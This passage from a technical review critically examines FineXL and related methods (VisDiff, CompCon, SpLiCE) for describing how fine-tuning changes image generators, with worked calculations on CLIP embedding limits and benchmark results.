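To test this, Wang and Gao had Stable Diffusion 3.5 generate images from ordinary prompts and from the same prompts with a concept added. They then compared the average shift between the two sets of images with the concept's text vector. The cosine similarity was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was lower with older generators, at 0.52 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.34 for 1.4. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from generators that don't follow the prompt well, and the true agreement between the encoders may be higher than 0.72.

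Even so, 0.72 is a loose match for a method that aims to explain 80% of a shift's length. Suppose fine-tuning made a model more vivid and changed nothing else, and the VLM named the change perfectly. With a similarity of 0.72, the best possible weight for "vivid" would still leave

√(1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.69

or 69% of the length, unexplained. A single concept could meet the 20% limit only with a similarity of about 0.98. FineXL would therefore keep adding concepts, and these would describe the mismatch between the encoders instead of anything the fine-tuning did. Concepts with small weights deserve little trust for this reason. Wang and Gao leave them out of their charts.

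The method also assumes that concepts add up, so that the vector for "vibrant and abstract" is a weighted sum of the vectors for "vibrant" and "abstract". Wang and Gao chose the best weights for such pairs and found that the sum had a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the vector for the combined phrase. In 512 dimensions, a common size for CLIP, the best weighted sum of two random vectors would typically reach only about √(2/512) ≈ 0.06. Concepts therefore add up to some extent, but at a similarity of 0.79, the part of the combined vector that the sum doesn't explain is still 61% as long as the vector itself.

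This check used only text, but the shift that FineXL splits comes from images, which seem to follow the rule less well. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that additive structure is clearest in text embeddings and more distorted in CLIP's image embeddings. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. They pasted two pictures into opposite corners of a blank image, embedded the result, and looked for the closest weighted sum of the two pictures' own vectors. The average similarity was 0.75 or 0.76, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.88 when they joined two captions instead.

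Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ran a stricter test in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They used sets of images that systematically combine properties such as shape, colour and position, and tried to rebuild each image's vector as a sum with one part per property. Across CLIP and other encoders, the sums explained 40% to 60% of the measured variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Their results supported FineXL's other premise more strongly, that different concepts point in nearly perpendicular directions. Directions for different properties had an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for directions within the same property.

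Wang and Gao ran their own checks on four encoder pairs:

| Encoder pair | Do concepts add up? | Do text and image shifts agree? | Similarity between different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| ALIGN | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

*Higher is better in the first two columns of numbers, and closer to zero is better in the last.*

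FineXL uses CLIP, which has the best agreement between text and images and is nearly as additive as ALIGN. The differences among the four models compared are small, and all four share the basic problem that they match words to images only loosely.

*SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) shows that correcting for the modality gap can help. It uses canonical correlation analysis to find directions that images and their captions share, then builds concept vectors from the image side. On 500 classes of photographs, vectors rebuilt from these concepts had an average similarity of 0.99 to the originals, compared with 0.58 for the SpLiCE method of Bhalla and colleagues. But SCoCCA needs labelled photographs to name its directions, whereas FineXL can use any phrase a VLM proposes.

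### Which VLM proposes the concepts

A concept that the VLM never mentions can't receive a score. To compare VLMs, Wang and Gao used a synthetic dataset of 15 image styles, whose descriptions they had written. Each VLM listed concepts for a style, and a strong language model then had to pick the matching description from 5, 10 or 15 options.

| VLM | 5 alternatives | 10 alternatives | 15 alternatives |
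|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 100% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 93.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Guessing | 20% | 10% | 6.7% |

Each of the 15 styles is worth 6.7 percentage points, so GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2-VL in the hardest version is two styles, 14 against 12. Wang and Gao name GPT-4o as an example of a suitable judge, and a model may be better at interpreting its own lists than another model's.

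The test is also lenient, because a list with "cartoonish" and four false concepts could still lead the judge to the cartoon style. A score of 93.3% therefore does not mean that 93.3% of the concepts were true. The fit has to give false concepts small weights. All three VLMs date from 2024, and current ones should produce better lists, but that would not bring CLIP's text and image directions closer together.

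The exact wording of the instructions matters little. Wang and Gao had GPT-4o write a shorter and a longer version, then used these and the original to rank models with 10 known degrees of fine-tuning. The average ranking error was 0.7 places for all three. With 5 degrees, it was 0.5 for the shorter version and 0.4 for the other two.

### How many concepts a description needs

The limit on the remainder controls how long the list gets. Wang and Gao tried eight settings on the synthetic dataset:

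| Limit on the remainder | Concepts needed | Actual remainder | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | never reached | 0.094 | – |
| 0.05 | never reached | 0.093 | – |
| 0.1 | 68 | 0.098 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 0.192 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 0.280 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 0.383 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.428 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.541 | 1.1 |

*Limits and remainders are fractions of the length of V_div. The ranking error is the average number of places by which the scores misplace a model among 10 degrees of fine-tuning.*

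Wang and Gao attribute the floor of about 0.09 to parts of the embedding space that can't be fully decomposed. They chose a limit of 0.2, but their figures support 0.3 at least as well, since it gives the same ranking error with 19 concepts instead of 33. A shorter list is also easier to read, and Bhalla and colleagues cite a study in which people best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

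Even 19 is a lot, because each model in the ranking test was fine-tuned on a single style. A style can include several real changes (a cartoon has flat colours, thick outlines and simple shapes), but probably not 33. This fits the earlier calculation that most of the list only makes up for the mismatch between words and images. Five concepts were enough to rank the models with an average error of 1.1 places, so most of the useful information seems to be in the largest weights.

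Enough vectors can fit any shift, so a small remainder alone proves little. In a 512-dimensional space, 33 random directions would explain about 33/512, or 6%, of a shift's squared length, which leaves about 97% of its length. FineXL's remainder of 19% is far smaller. But phrases about pictures probably occupy only a small part of the space, so even irrelevant phrases might do better than random directions. A fairer control would fit the same shift with 33 phrases from an unrelated model's list and compare the two remainders.

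### Changes that cancel out

FineXL averages the image shifts before it fits any concepts. If fine-tuning pushes some prompts one way and others the opposite way, the average can be zero. This could easily happen with a model fine-tuned on pictures with moderately strong colours, which would make bright scenes duller and dull scenes brighter:

| Prompt | Change in the "vivid" direction |
|---|---|
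| A beach at noon | −0.4 |
| A flower market | −0.4 |
| A cave | +0.4 |
| A foggy harbour | +0.4 |
| **Average** | **0** |

Every image has changed considerably, but "vivid" gets a weight of 0. Adding more prompts would not help if the mix stayed the same. With a different mix, say three bright scenes for every dull one, the average would be −0.2, and FineXL would report that the model had become less vivid in general. FineXL also has no minimum size for the shift. The limit on the remainder is a fraction of V_div, so the program would try to explain even a tiny shift that was entirely random variation.

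Fitting the same concepts to each prompt's shift separately would solve the cancellation problem. In an ordinary least-squares fit with a fixed list of concepts that don't duplicate one another, the average of the separate weights equals the weight for the average shift, so the analyst keeps that result and also learns how much the weights vary across prompts. In this example, the weights have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and sorting the prompts by weight would show that bright scenes became duller and dull ones brighter. SpLiCE similarly splits each image's vector into concepts before pooling the results for a set.

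Some of the spread, however, comes from the random starting noise of the two images. The analyst can estimate how much by generating the base model's images twice with different seeds and fitting the same concepts to the differences between the two sets. Taking the absolute value of each weight before averaging would also prevent cancellation and would give "vivid" a score of 0.4 here. But random variation would then give even an unchanged model a positive score for every concept.

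### Redundant concepts that pass the filter

The filter adds up cosines with their signs, so a positive overlap with one concept can cancel a negative overlap with another. Suppose FineXL has kept "vivid", at (1, 0), and "abstract", at (0, 1), and the next candidate is "photographic", at (0.71, −0.71). Its overlap is

0.71 + (−0.71) = 0

This is a perfect score, and the candidate passes. But "photographic" adds nothing new, because its vector is 0.71 times "vivid" minus 0.71 times "abstract".

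Once all three concepts are on the list, the weights are no longer unique. Here are two ways to produce the shift (0.6, 0.3):

| | "vivid" | "abstract" | "photographic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second solution | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 |

Both solutions fit equally well. In the first, the model has become twice as vivid as abstract, and in the second, the reverse. Which one a user gets depends on the software, which often picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, here roughly 0.53, 0.38 and 0.11. In a real run, this problem arises only if the first two concepts leave too large a remainder, since FineXL would otherwise stop before the third. With dozens of concepts, this is usually the case.

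Opposites could cause a similar failure. If "dull" pointed exactly away from "vivid", its overlap would be −1 and it would pass the filter. "Vibrant" would then score +1 with "vivid" and −1 with "dull", for a total of 0, and the filter would let in a synonym it is supposed to remove. This extreme case is unlikely because CLIP does not place opposites in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues measured 71 pairs of opposites and found an average cosine of 0.72, or 0.14 after subtracting the average concept vector. Smaller negative overlaps can still add up over a long list.

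Using absolute values would fix the example, since 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42 is well above any sensible limit. It would also make the averages in the encoder comparison more informative, because large positive and negative cosines could cancel out to give an average of 0.03. Gordon and colleagues use absolute cosines for this reason when they measure how independent their concepts are.

A sum of absolute values grows with the list, so it can reject a candidate that is almost entirely new. A candidate with a cosine of 0.05 to each of 30 kept concepts would score 1.5 and fail, but if those concepts are perpendicular to each other, they can reproduce only 30 × 0.05² = 7.5% of its squared length. The most direct test is to fit the candidate with the concepts already on the list and reject it if the remainder is small. The remainder is zero for "photographic" and 96% of the candidate's length in the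 example with 30 small overlaps.

Comparing concepts only in pairs is not enough. SpLiCE removes a concept if its similarity to another exceeds 0.9. This catches synonyms but would keep "photographic", whose highest similarity to any other concept is 0.71.

### Different orders, different descriptions

FineXL compares each concept only with those it has already kept and stops at the first list that fits well enough, so the result depends on the order of the candidates.

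Return to the shift (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and add a third candidate, "psychedelic", at (0.8, 0.6, 0). Suppose the filter rejects any concept with an overlap above 0.7. If "vivid" comes first, "psychedelic" has an overlap of 0.8 and fails, "abstract" passes, and the result is the same as before. If "psychedelic" comes first, "vivid" fails instead. "Psychedelic" alone leaves 23% unexplained, so FineXL goes on to add "abstract", whose overlap is 0.6. The best weights are now 0.75 for "psychedelic" and −0.15 for "abstract":

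0.75 · (0.8, 0.6, 0) − 0.15 · (0, 1, 0) = (0.6, 0.3, 0)

Both lists leave the same 15% unexplained, but one user would read that the model had become more abstract, and the other that it had become less abstract. The negative weight only corrects for the abstraction already in "psychedelic".

Taking the absolute values of the cosines would not change this outcome, because all the cosines here are positive or zero. Fitting each prompt separately would not help either, because the list of concepts would be the same.

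One way to remove the effect of order is to fit all the candidates at once and penalise large weights, as SpLiCE and SCoCCA do with a method called the lasso. It minimises

‖V_div − Σⱼ wⱼ · f(Cⱼ)‖² + λ · Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. With a very small λ, the lasso would return about 0.5 for "psychedelic" and 0.2 for "vivid", because those weights have the smallest total. This is a third description with the same 15% remainder. It no longer depends on the order of the candidates, but the penalty has chosen it, and nothing in the images makes it more accurate than the other two.

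SpLiCE also forbids negative weights. Bhalla and colleagues argue that negative weights often have no clear meaning, since "tiger" has no opposite, and found that allowing them made the concepts match human captions less well. But a comparison of two models needs some way to report what became rarer. CLIP does not represent "dull" as the opposite of "vivid", so it is safer to include both words as candidates than to read a negative weight for one as a positive weight for the other.

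An analyst can also calculate how far the shift goes in each concept's direction on its own:

V_div · f(C) / ‖f(C)‖

This gives 0.6 for "vivid", 0.66 for "psychedelic" and 0.3 for "abstract", whatever else is on the list. These figures overlap, so they can't be added up, but they show that the images moved towards "abstract". If a concept's weight has the opposite sign to its figure here, the weight reflects the other concepts on the list. Running FineXL several times with the candidates in random order would also expose this problem, because the weight for "abstract" would switch between 0.3 and −0.15.

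## Checking that a reported difference is real

A phrase can score well and still describe the models incorrectly. It may have scored well by chance, CLIP may have scored the images incorrectly, or the settings may have affected one model more than the other. These errors require different checks, and Dunlap and colleagues ran several when they used VisDiff to compare Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1.

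### Testing on new prompts

The researchers first generated images with both models from PartiPrompts, a collection of test prompts, and used VisDiff to find features that were more common in version 2.1. They then scored the resulting phrases on images from DiffusionDB prompts, which had played no part in proposing them. These were the top five phrases, with their AUROCs for each collection:

| More common in version 2.1 | PartiPrompts | DiffusionDB |
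|---|---|---|
| Vibrant colours | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Colourful, dynamic collages of shapes or items | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Reflective surfaces | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Strong colour contrast | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Artworks on stands or in frames | 0.64 | 0.66 |

An AUROC of 0.70 indicates a modest difference. Suppose someone picks a random image from each model and guesses that the image with the higher score for "vibrant colours" comes from version 2.1. The guess will be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

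When there are many candidate phrases, some reach the top by luck, and their scores should fall back to about 0.5 on new images. A phrase that is true only of the first kind of prompt should also score lower on another kind. Neither happened here, as the five phrases averaged 0.68 on PartiPrompts and 0.69 on DiffusionDB. However, they are fewer than five separate findings, because three concern colour and the same images could score highly on all three.

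DiffusionDB isn't a neutral test either, because it came out before version 2 and so contains prompts that users wrote for version 1. Willison (2022) noted in *29th November 2022* that many old tricks, such as adding "Greg Rutkowski" to get high-quality fantasy art, no longer worked in version 2.0. Some differences on DiffusionDB may come from keywords like this, and those differences might not appear with prompts written for version 2.

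New prompts can also test a claim about when a difference appears. In CompCon, the later method by Dunlap and colleagues, a language model describes the kind of prompt that brings out a feature and writes 25 new prompts of that kind. Both models generate images from them, and the program calculates the share of prompts for which the feature appears in only one model's images. The language model then revises its description and repeats the process. For the "wet streets" that PixArt tended to add, this share rose from 8% with the first description to 52% with the last, which specified bleak urban scenes.

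CompCon keeps the description with the highest share, so 52% is probably somewhat too high. A fair estimate would need another batch of prompts. The new prompts may also have something in common that the description leaves out. In one case, most of them were alliterative, such as "horrified hamburger" and "nervous notebook".

### Measuring the pixels

The AUROCs for both prompt collections come from the same CLIP model, so new prompts can't reveal a phrase that CLIP consistently misreads. Measuring the pixels avoids CLIP altogether. To check the claim about colour, Dunlap and colleagues calculated the average saturation, which is low for greyish colours and high for intense ones:

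| Prompts | Version 2.1 | Version 1.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartiPrompts | 112.61 | 110.45 | 2.16 |
| DiffusionDB | 97.96 | 93.49 | 4.47 |

Version 2.1 has the higher saturation in both cases, but only by about 2% and 5%. The first difference could be due to chance. If saturation has a standard deviation of 50 across images (presumably on a scale of 0 to 255), the standard error with 1,634 images per model is about 1.7, nearly as large as the difference. Comparing images from the same prompt would reduce this error.

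On the same assumption, the DiffusionDB difference would be too large to be due to chance, but saturation would have an AUROC of only about 0.53, far below the 0.70 for CLIP's "vibrant colours" score. That score would then mostly reflect something other than saturation, perhaps contrast or the variety of colours.

To check for frames, the researchers used an edge detector to find straight white lines 5 to 20 pixels thick and more than 300 pixels long, in images 512 pixels wide. On DiffusionDB prompts, 13.6% of version 2.1's images had such lines, compared with 5.4% of version 1.4's. With thousands of images per model, this gap is far too large to be chance. Some of the lines may belong to windows or road markings, but these would explain the gap only if they were more common in version 2.1.

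The lines account for only part of the phrase's score, however. If they were the only difference between the models and CLIP recognised every one, the AUROC would be

0.5 + (0.136 − 0.054) / 2 ≈ 0.54

but the phrase about artworks on stands or in frames scored 0.66. The rest may come from darker frames, from stands, or from images that merely look like works of art. The measurement therefore supports "more white borders" better than it supports the full phrase. The researchers report no pixel measurement for "reflective surfaces", which is harder to define in pixels, so that finding rests on CLIP alone.

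Another method can provide further evidence. Wang and Gao later used FineXL to compare versions 1.4 and 2.1, with the older version 1.1 as the base for both. They also found more vibrant and contrasting colours in version 2.1, but their discussion doesn't mention frames. FineXL gets its phrases directly from images, so an error in VisDiff's captions is unlikely to explain both colour results. But both methods rely on a CLIP model, so they could share some errors, and Wang and Gao already knew VisDiff's result.

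### What the comparison leaves open

These checks are good evidence that the two sets of images differ in colour and in white borders. They don't show that fine-tuning caused the differences, because version 2.1 is not a fine-tuned version of 1.4. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers trained version 2 from scratch. Version 2 also replaces OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP. This is therefore closer to a comparison of two separate models, and a typical fine-tuned model may differ less from its base.

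Comparing Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 2.0 would be a better test. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the filter against adult content had removed many pictures of people from the training data for 2.0, so the company relaxed it and fine-tuned the model again. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, the developers trained the 512-pixel version for another 220,000 steps and raised the filter's cutoff for the estimated probability that an image is unsafe from 0.1 to 0.98. A good description of how the two models differ should mention people.

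The settings may also have contributed to the differences between 1.4 and 2.1. Both models ran with a guidance factor of 7.5 and the same long negative prompt, which is a list of things to avoid. With a negative prompt, each step uses

n + 7.5 · (p − n)

where p is the model's noise prediction for the ordinary prompt and n is its prediction for the negative prompt. This steers the image towards the first and away from the second. The list included "cropped" and "out of frame". Steering away from these could produce pictures with a border around them, or even a literal frame.

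The same negative prompt may affect the two models differently. Stability AI reported that negative prompts worked very well in version 2.0 and even better in 2.1, and Willison also found them very effective in 2.0. If version 2.1 responds more strongly than 1.4, the negative prompt may have caused some of the extra borders, and in that case someone who left it out would see fewer of them.

Recounting the white lines in images generated without the negative prompt would show whether the gap depends on that prompt. If the shares were then 6% for version 2.1 and 5% for version 1.4, the gap would have shrunk from 8.2 percentage points to 1, so most of the original gap would depend on the negative prompt.

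Image size is another possible cause. The images were 512 pixels wide, but the researchers used the standard release of version 2.1, which continues from the 768-pixel version of 2.0, according to Microsoft Foundry's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*. Running a model below its usual size can change its images. Repeating the comparison with the 512-pixel version of 2.1 would show whether that happened here.

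### Comparing the base model with itself

A method that searches through many phrases may find differences where there are none. To see how often this happens, an analyst can split the base model's images into two sets and run the whole procedure on them, including the step that proposes phrases. The simplest way to make the sets is to generate two images per prompt with different seeds and put one in each.

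The highest AUROC from this run shows how well a false phrase can score, but a single run gives only a rough estimate. Suppose the analyst does 19 such runs, and the top score from the comparison with the fine-tuned model is higher than the top score from every one of them. If the models did not differ, the chance of this would be 1 in 20, or 5%. This calculation holds only if the base model and the fine-tuned model also use different seeds.

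Laria and colleagues compared two batches of images generated from one unchanged model. When Dunlap and colleagues fully shuffled the images between two sets, VisDiff almost never returned the original difference, but other false phrases could still have passed. Counting every phrase that passes is more informative than checking only for the original difference.

For CompCon, Dunlap and colleagues instead scored five random, made-up features on ten pairs of image sets that really did differ. None appeared to separate the sets on more than 1% of prompts, compared with 15% for real features. This is an easy test, though, because a VLM's mistakes are likely to be more plausible than random features.

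An analyst can test whether a setting contributes to a reported difference by comparing a model with itself and changing only that setting, for example by running version 2.1 with and without the negative prompt. If the phrase about frames appears again, the negative prompt is at least part of the cause. Comparing the model with itself under identical settings can't show what the settings do.

### Asking people to sort the images

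According to Dunlap and colleagues, many of CompCon's failures came from CLIP. In one case CLIP registered a difference in "formal attire" when both images showed formal attire, and in another it registered "glowing red eyes" when neither image had them. People can catch such errors by sorting images without knowing which model made them.

For each prompt, a person sees one image from each model, in random order, and picks the one that better fits the phrase. If the phrase describes no visible difference, people will pick the fine-tuned model's image about half the time. With 100 pairs, random guessing would produce 40 to 60 such picks about 96% of the time, so 70 would be strong evidence of a real difference. The pairs should be a random sample, because choosing the most striking ones would exaggerate the difference.

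Researchers often use an easier test, in which people see the images already grouped and judge whether a description fits. To check CompCon's benchmark, four doctoral students each examined ten pairs of image sets, wrote down the differences they noticed, and then judged the official answer. They confirmed the official answer in all 40 cases, and their own descriptions matched it in 36. The 36 matches are stronger evidence, because people may agree with an answer just because they were given it.

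CLIP can also do the sorting. In a study of what makes photographs memorable, Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to find 25 phrases typical of memorable images and 25 typical of forgettable ones. CLIP then assigned each test image to the group of its closest phrase, and 89.8% of the assignments were correct. Together, the phrases therefore separate the two groups well. But the result doesn't show which individual phrases are accurate, and sorting with CLIP can't reveal CLIP's own mistakes.

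### Adding the description to the prompt

A true description can cover only a small part of the change. An analyst can check how much it covers by adding it to the base model's prompts. If the base model's images for "a dog in a park, vibrant colours" resemble the fine-tuned model's images for "a dog in a park", the description covers much of the change.

CLIP's image embeddings can measure the resemblance. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the average image vector by (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), as in the FineXL example. Adding words to the base model's prompts produces these shifts:

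| Added words | Shift in the base model's images | Cosine similarity to the fine-tuning shift |
|---|---|---|
| "vivid" | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.88 |
| "vivid and abstract" | (0.5, 0.3, 0) | 0.99 |

The second description reproduces the direction of the change more closely. Unlike FineXL's fit, this test compares images with images, so the mismatch between CLIP's text and image directions does not affect it. But cosine similarity does not measure the size of a shift, so the analyst also has to compare the lengths of the shifts.

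A low similarity is harder to interpret because the base model may not have followed the added words. This is a particular risk with older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose images followed added concepts much less closely in Wang and Gao's tests. The analyst should therefore check the base model's new images first. If adding "vibrant colours" did not make them more colourful, the test gives no information about the description.

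Dunlap and colleagues used the same technique to create the known differences in CompCon's benchmark. They also inspected the images to make sure that most from the altered prompts showed the feature and most others did not. Neither they nor Wang and Gao used the technique to check a description of a fine-tuned model.

### Repeating the run

Most of these methods use random samples and a language model whose answers can vary, so one run may miss a real difference. If a correct phrase has a 60% chance of appearing in each run, it will appear at least once in three runs about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). Repeating the run also shows which phrases appear consistently and which depend on a particular sample.

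Replacing a component can show whether a result depends on a particular model. When Dunlap and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller VLM IDEFICS for finding features, CompCon's score for its top feature fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. When they also used a smaller language model, it fell to 0.39. In a separate test, they kept GPT-4o but withheld the images for 25% of its proposals. The score was again 0.56, because the scoring step filtered out most of the bad guesses.

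Repeating a run doesn't help with an error that affects every run. If the negative prompt caused the extra frames in version 2.1, ten runs with that prompt would probably all show more frames. Changing one setting at a time is more informative than repeating the same run.

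## Accuracy on models whose changes are known

A description is easiest to check when someone already knows what the fine-tuning changed. To test FineXL, the method they introduced, Wang and Gao fine-tuned generators in controlled ways and compared FineXL with VisDiff, GSCLIP, Diff Caption, Chg2Cap and a "naive" method that prompts GPT-4o to list the changed aspects with scores. This is the only direct comparison of these methods on fine-tuned generators, and it comes from FineXL's developers. A later test by Qiu and colleagues includes VisDiff but not FineXL, GSCLIP or Diff Caption, and it measures whether a method can find an adapter's main hidden concept, not how much the model has changed.

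### Ranking ten degrees of one style

In the main test, Wang and Gao fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one style at a time. They made ten versions by varying the number of training steps from 20 to 200, on the assumption that more steps produce a stronger style. Each method then had to put the ten versions in order. The styles came from three datasets:

- **Synthetic:** 400 images in 15 styles, which the researchers generated with Stable Diffusion 3.5 from prompts such as "a cartoon style photo" followed by an ordinary caption.
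- **Style transfer:** 2,500 pictures in 50 styles.
- **WikiArt:** paintings by the 15 artists with the most works in the collection, with each artist counting as one style.

The error is the average number of places by which a method's ranking of the models is off. Suppose five versions of a model, from least to most trained, get scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.12, 0.31 and 0.40 for "cartoonish". The second and third are swapped, so each is one place off, and the error is 2/5 = 0.4.

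FineXL and the naive method output numbers. For methods that output only text, GPT-4o received the description and gave it a score from 1 to 10. These were the errors for ten levels:

| Method | Synthetic | Style transfer | WikiArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineXL | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| VisDiff | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| GSCLIP | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Naive method | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Chg2Cap | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
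| Diff Caption | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

FineXL did best on all three datasets. Wang and Gao state that it reduced the error by 56% on both synthetic and real-world data, but this figure fits only the synthetic dataset, where the error fell from VisDiff's 1.6 to 0.7. The reduction was about 24% on style transfer, where the naive method was the best competitor, and about 36% on WikiArt.

### What guessing would score

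If a method puts n models in random order, a model with true rank i is equally likely to get any rank j. Averaging the distance |i − j| over all combinations gives

(n² − 1) / (3n)

For ten models this is 99/30 = 3.3, close to the approximation n/3 given in *How permutations displace points and stretch intervals* (2015). Diff Caption, with errors of 3.1 to 3.7, therefore did about as well as random guessing.

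A method can also score better than 3.3 without distinguishing the models at all. If all ten get the same score and share the middle rank of 5.5, the error is

2 × (4.5 + 3.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5) / 10 = 2.5

This matters because GPT-4o could give several descriptions the same score, and Wang and Gao do not explain how they ranked ties. GSCLIP's errors were 2.6 on style transfer and 2.5 on WikiArt, and VisDiff's were 2.5 and 2.2. On those two datasets, the descriptions from GSCLIP and VisDiff may have contained almost no information about the strength of the style. FineXL's errors are well below 2.5 on all three datasets, which is stronger evidence for FineXL than the percentage reductions are.

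The researchers also repeated the synthetic test with fewer levels:

| Levels | FineXL | VisDiff | GSCLIP | Naive method | Chg2Cap | Diff Caption | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

*The last column comes from the formula above.*

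Errors grow with the number of levels partly because a model can be further out of place in a longer list. As the number of levels grows, FineXL's error stays between about a fifth and a quarter of the error from random ordering, while VisDiff's rises from under a quarter to about half. With only three levels, VisDiff was just as good as FineXL at separating weak, medium and strong versions of a style, which may be all that someone choosing a model needs.

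A single ranking of three models can only have an error of 0, 0.67 or 1.33, so 0.2 must be an average over several rankings. Wang and Gao don't report how many rankings there were or how much they varied, which makes small gaps, such as VisDiff's 1.6 against GSCLIP's 1.8, hard to interpret.

### Turning descriptions into numbers

GPT-4o's conversion of descriptions into scores puts the text-only methods at a disadvantage. For example, "vibrant colours" could describe a model after either 100 or 200 training steps. Wang and Gao acknowledge that GPT-4o may give identical or arbitrary scores to descriptions without words of degree, such as "very" or "slightly". They argue that this is fair because such descriptions are too vague to show how much a model has changed.

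That is true of the text alone, but VisDiff and GSCLIP also calculate a score for every phrase. An analyst could rank ten models with VisDiff by comparing the average CLIP score of one phrase, such as "cartoon", on each model's images. The researchers seem to have used only the text, so their results show that FineXL's numbers are better than GPT-4o's reading of VisDiff's phrases, but not that they are better than VisDiff's own scores.

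The test also lacks a comparison with a method that uses no words. V_div is the average shift in the image embeddings. If more training moves the images further from the base model's, the length of V_div might be enough to rank the ten versions. FineXL's weights would then rank them well even if the concepts were poorly chosen, since the weights have to add up to a longer vector when the shift is larger. Comparing FineXL's ranking with one based only on the length of V_div would show how much the concepts contribute.

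### Mixing two styles

In a harder test, Wang and Gao fine-tuned each model on a mixture of images in two styles and images from the unchanged base model. Each style could have one of three levels, which allowed six mixtures. Levels of none, half and all of the training data would give six mixtures: only base-model images, half style A, all style A, half style B, all style B, or half of each style. A method got a case right if its scores, or GPT-4o's reading of its text, indicated the correct mixture.

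| Dataset | FineXL | VisDiff | GSCLIP | Naive method | Diff Caption | Chg2Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 94.4% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 72.2% | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| Style transfer | 94.4% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 44.4% |
| WikiArt | 88.8% | 83.3% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 44.4% |

Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/18, allowing for rounding. The simplest explanation is that each dataset had only 18 cases, perhaps six mixtures for each of three pairs of styles. If so, FineXL got 17, 17 and 16 cases right, and VisDiff got 14, 16 and 15. FineXL's lead would be three cases on the synthetic dataset and one on each of the other two.

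With so few cases, the true accuracies are very uncertain. For a result of 17 out of 18, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to nearly 100%. Wang and Gao state that FineXL reduced errors by at least 50%. This holds for the first two datasets, but on WikiArt errors fell by only a third, from three to two.

Random guessing among six mixtures would be right 17% of the time, so even Diff Caption did much better than chance here. The likely reason is that recognising a style is easier than judging its strength. Suppose a method always recognises which styles are present but can't tell half from all. It gets the base-only and half-and-half mixtures right and has to guess in the other four, so on average it gets

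2 + 4 × ½ = 4

out of six right, or 67%. The naive method scored close to this on all three datasets. VisDiff scored higher, so its descriptions probably do contain some information about strength, at least when the choice is between half and all.

### Results for other kinds of generator

Wang and Gao repeated the ten-level test on two generators that don't use diffusion. ControlGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns by trying to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Anole-7B is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts an image piece by piece, each from the pieces before it. The table compares FineXL's error with the lowest error among the other five methods:

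| Generator | Dataset | FineXL | Best other method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Synthetic | 0.7 | 1.6 (VisDiff) | 56% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Style transfer | 1.6 | 2.1 (naive) | 24% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | WikiArt | 1.4 | 2.2 (VisDiff) | 36% |
| ControlGAN | Synthetic | 0.9 | 1.5 (GSCLIP) | 40% |
| ControlGAN | Style transfer | 1.4 | 1.9 (VisDiff) | 26% |
| ControlGAN | WikiArt | 1.4 | 2.0 (GSCLIP) | 30% |
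| Anole-7B | Synthetic | 1.5 | 1.9 (GSCLIP) | 21% |
| Anole-7B | Style transfer | 0.7 | 1.0 (VisDiff) | 30% |
| Anole-7B | WikiArt | 1.8 | 2.3 (VisDiff) | 22% |

FineXL had the lowest error in all nine comparisons, which is much better evidence than the lowest error in any one of them. The median reduction in error was 30%, and the largest was 56%.

The results also vary a lot between generators. Style transfer was FineXL's worst dataset with Stable Diffusion and its best with Anole-7B. On the same dataset, Diff Caption's error was 3.7 with Stable Diffusion and 2.2 with ControlGAN, using the same method. Some of this variation may be due to chance.

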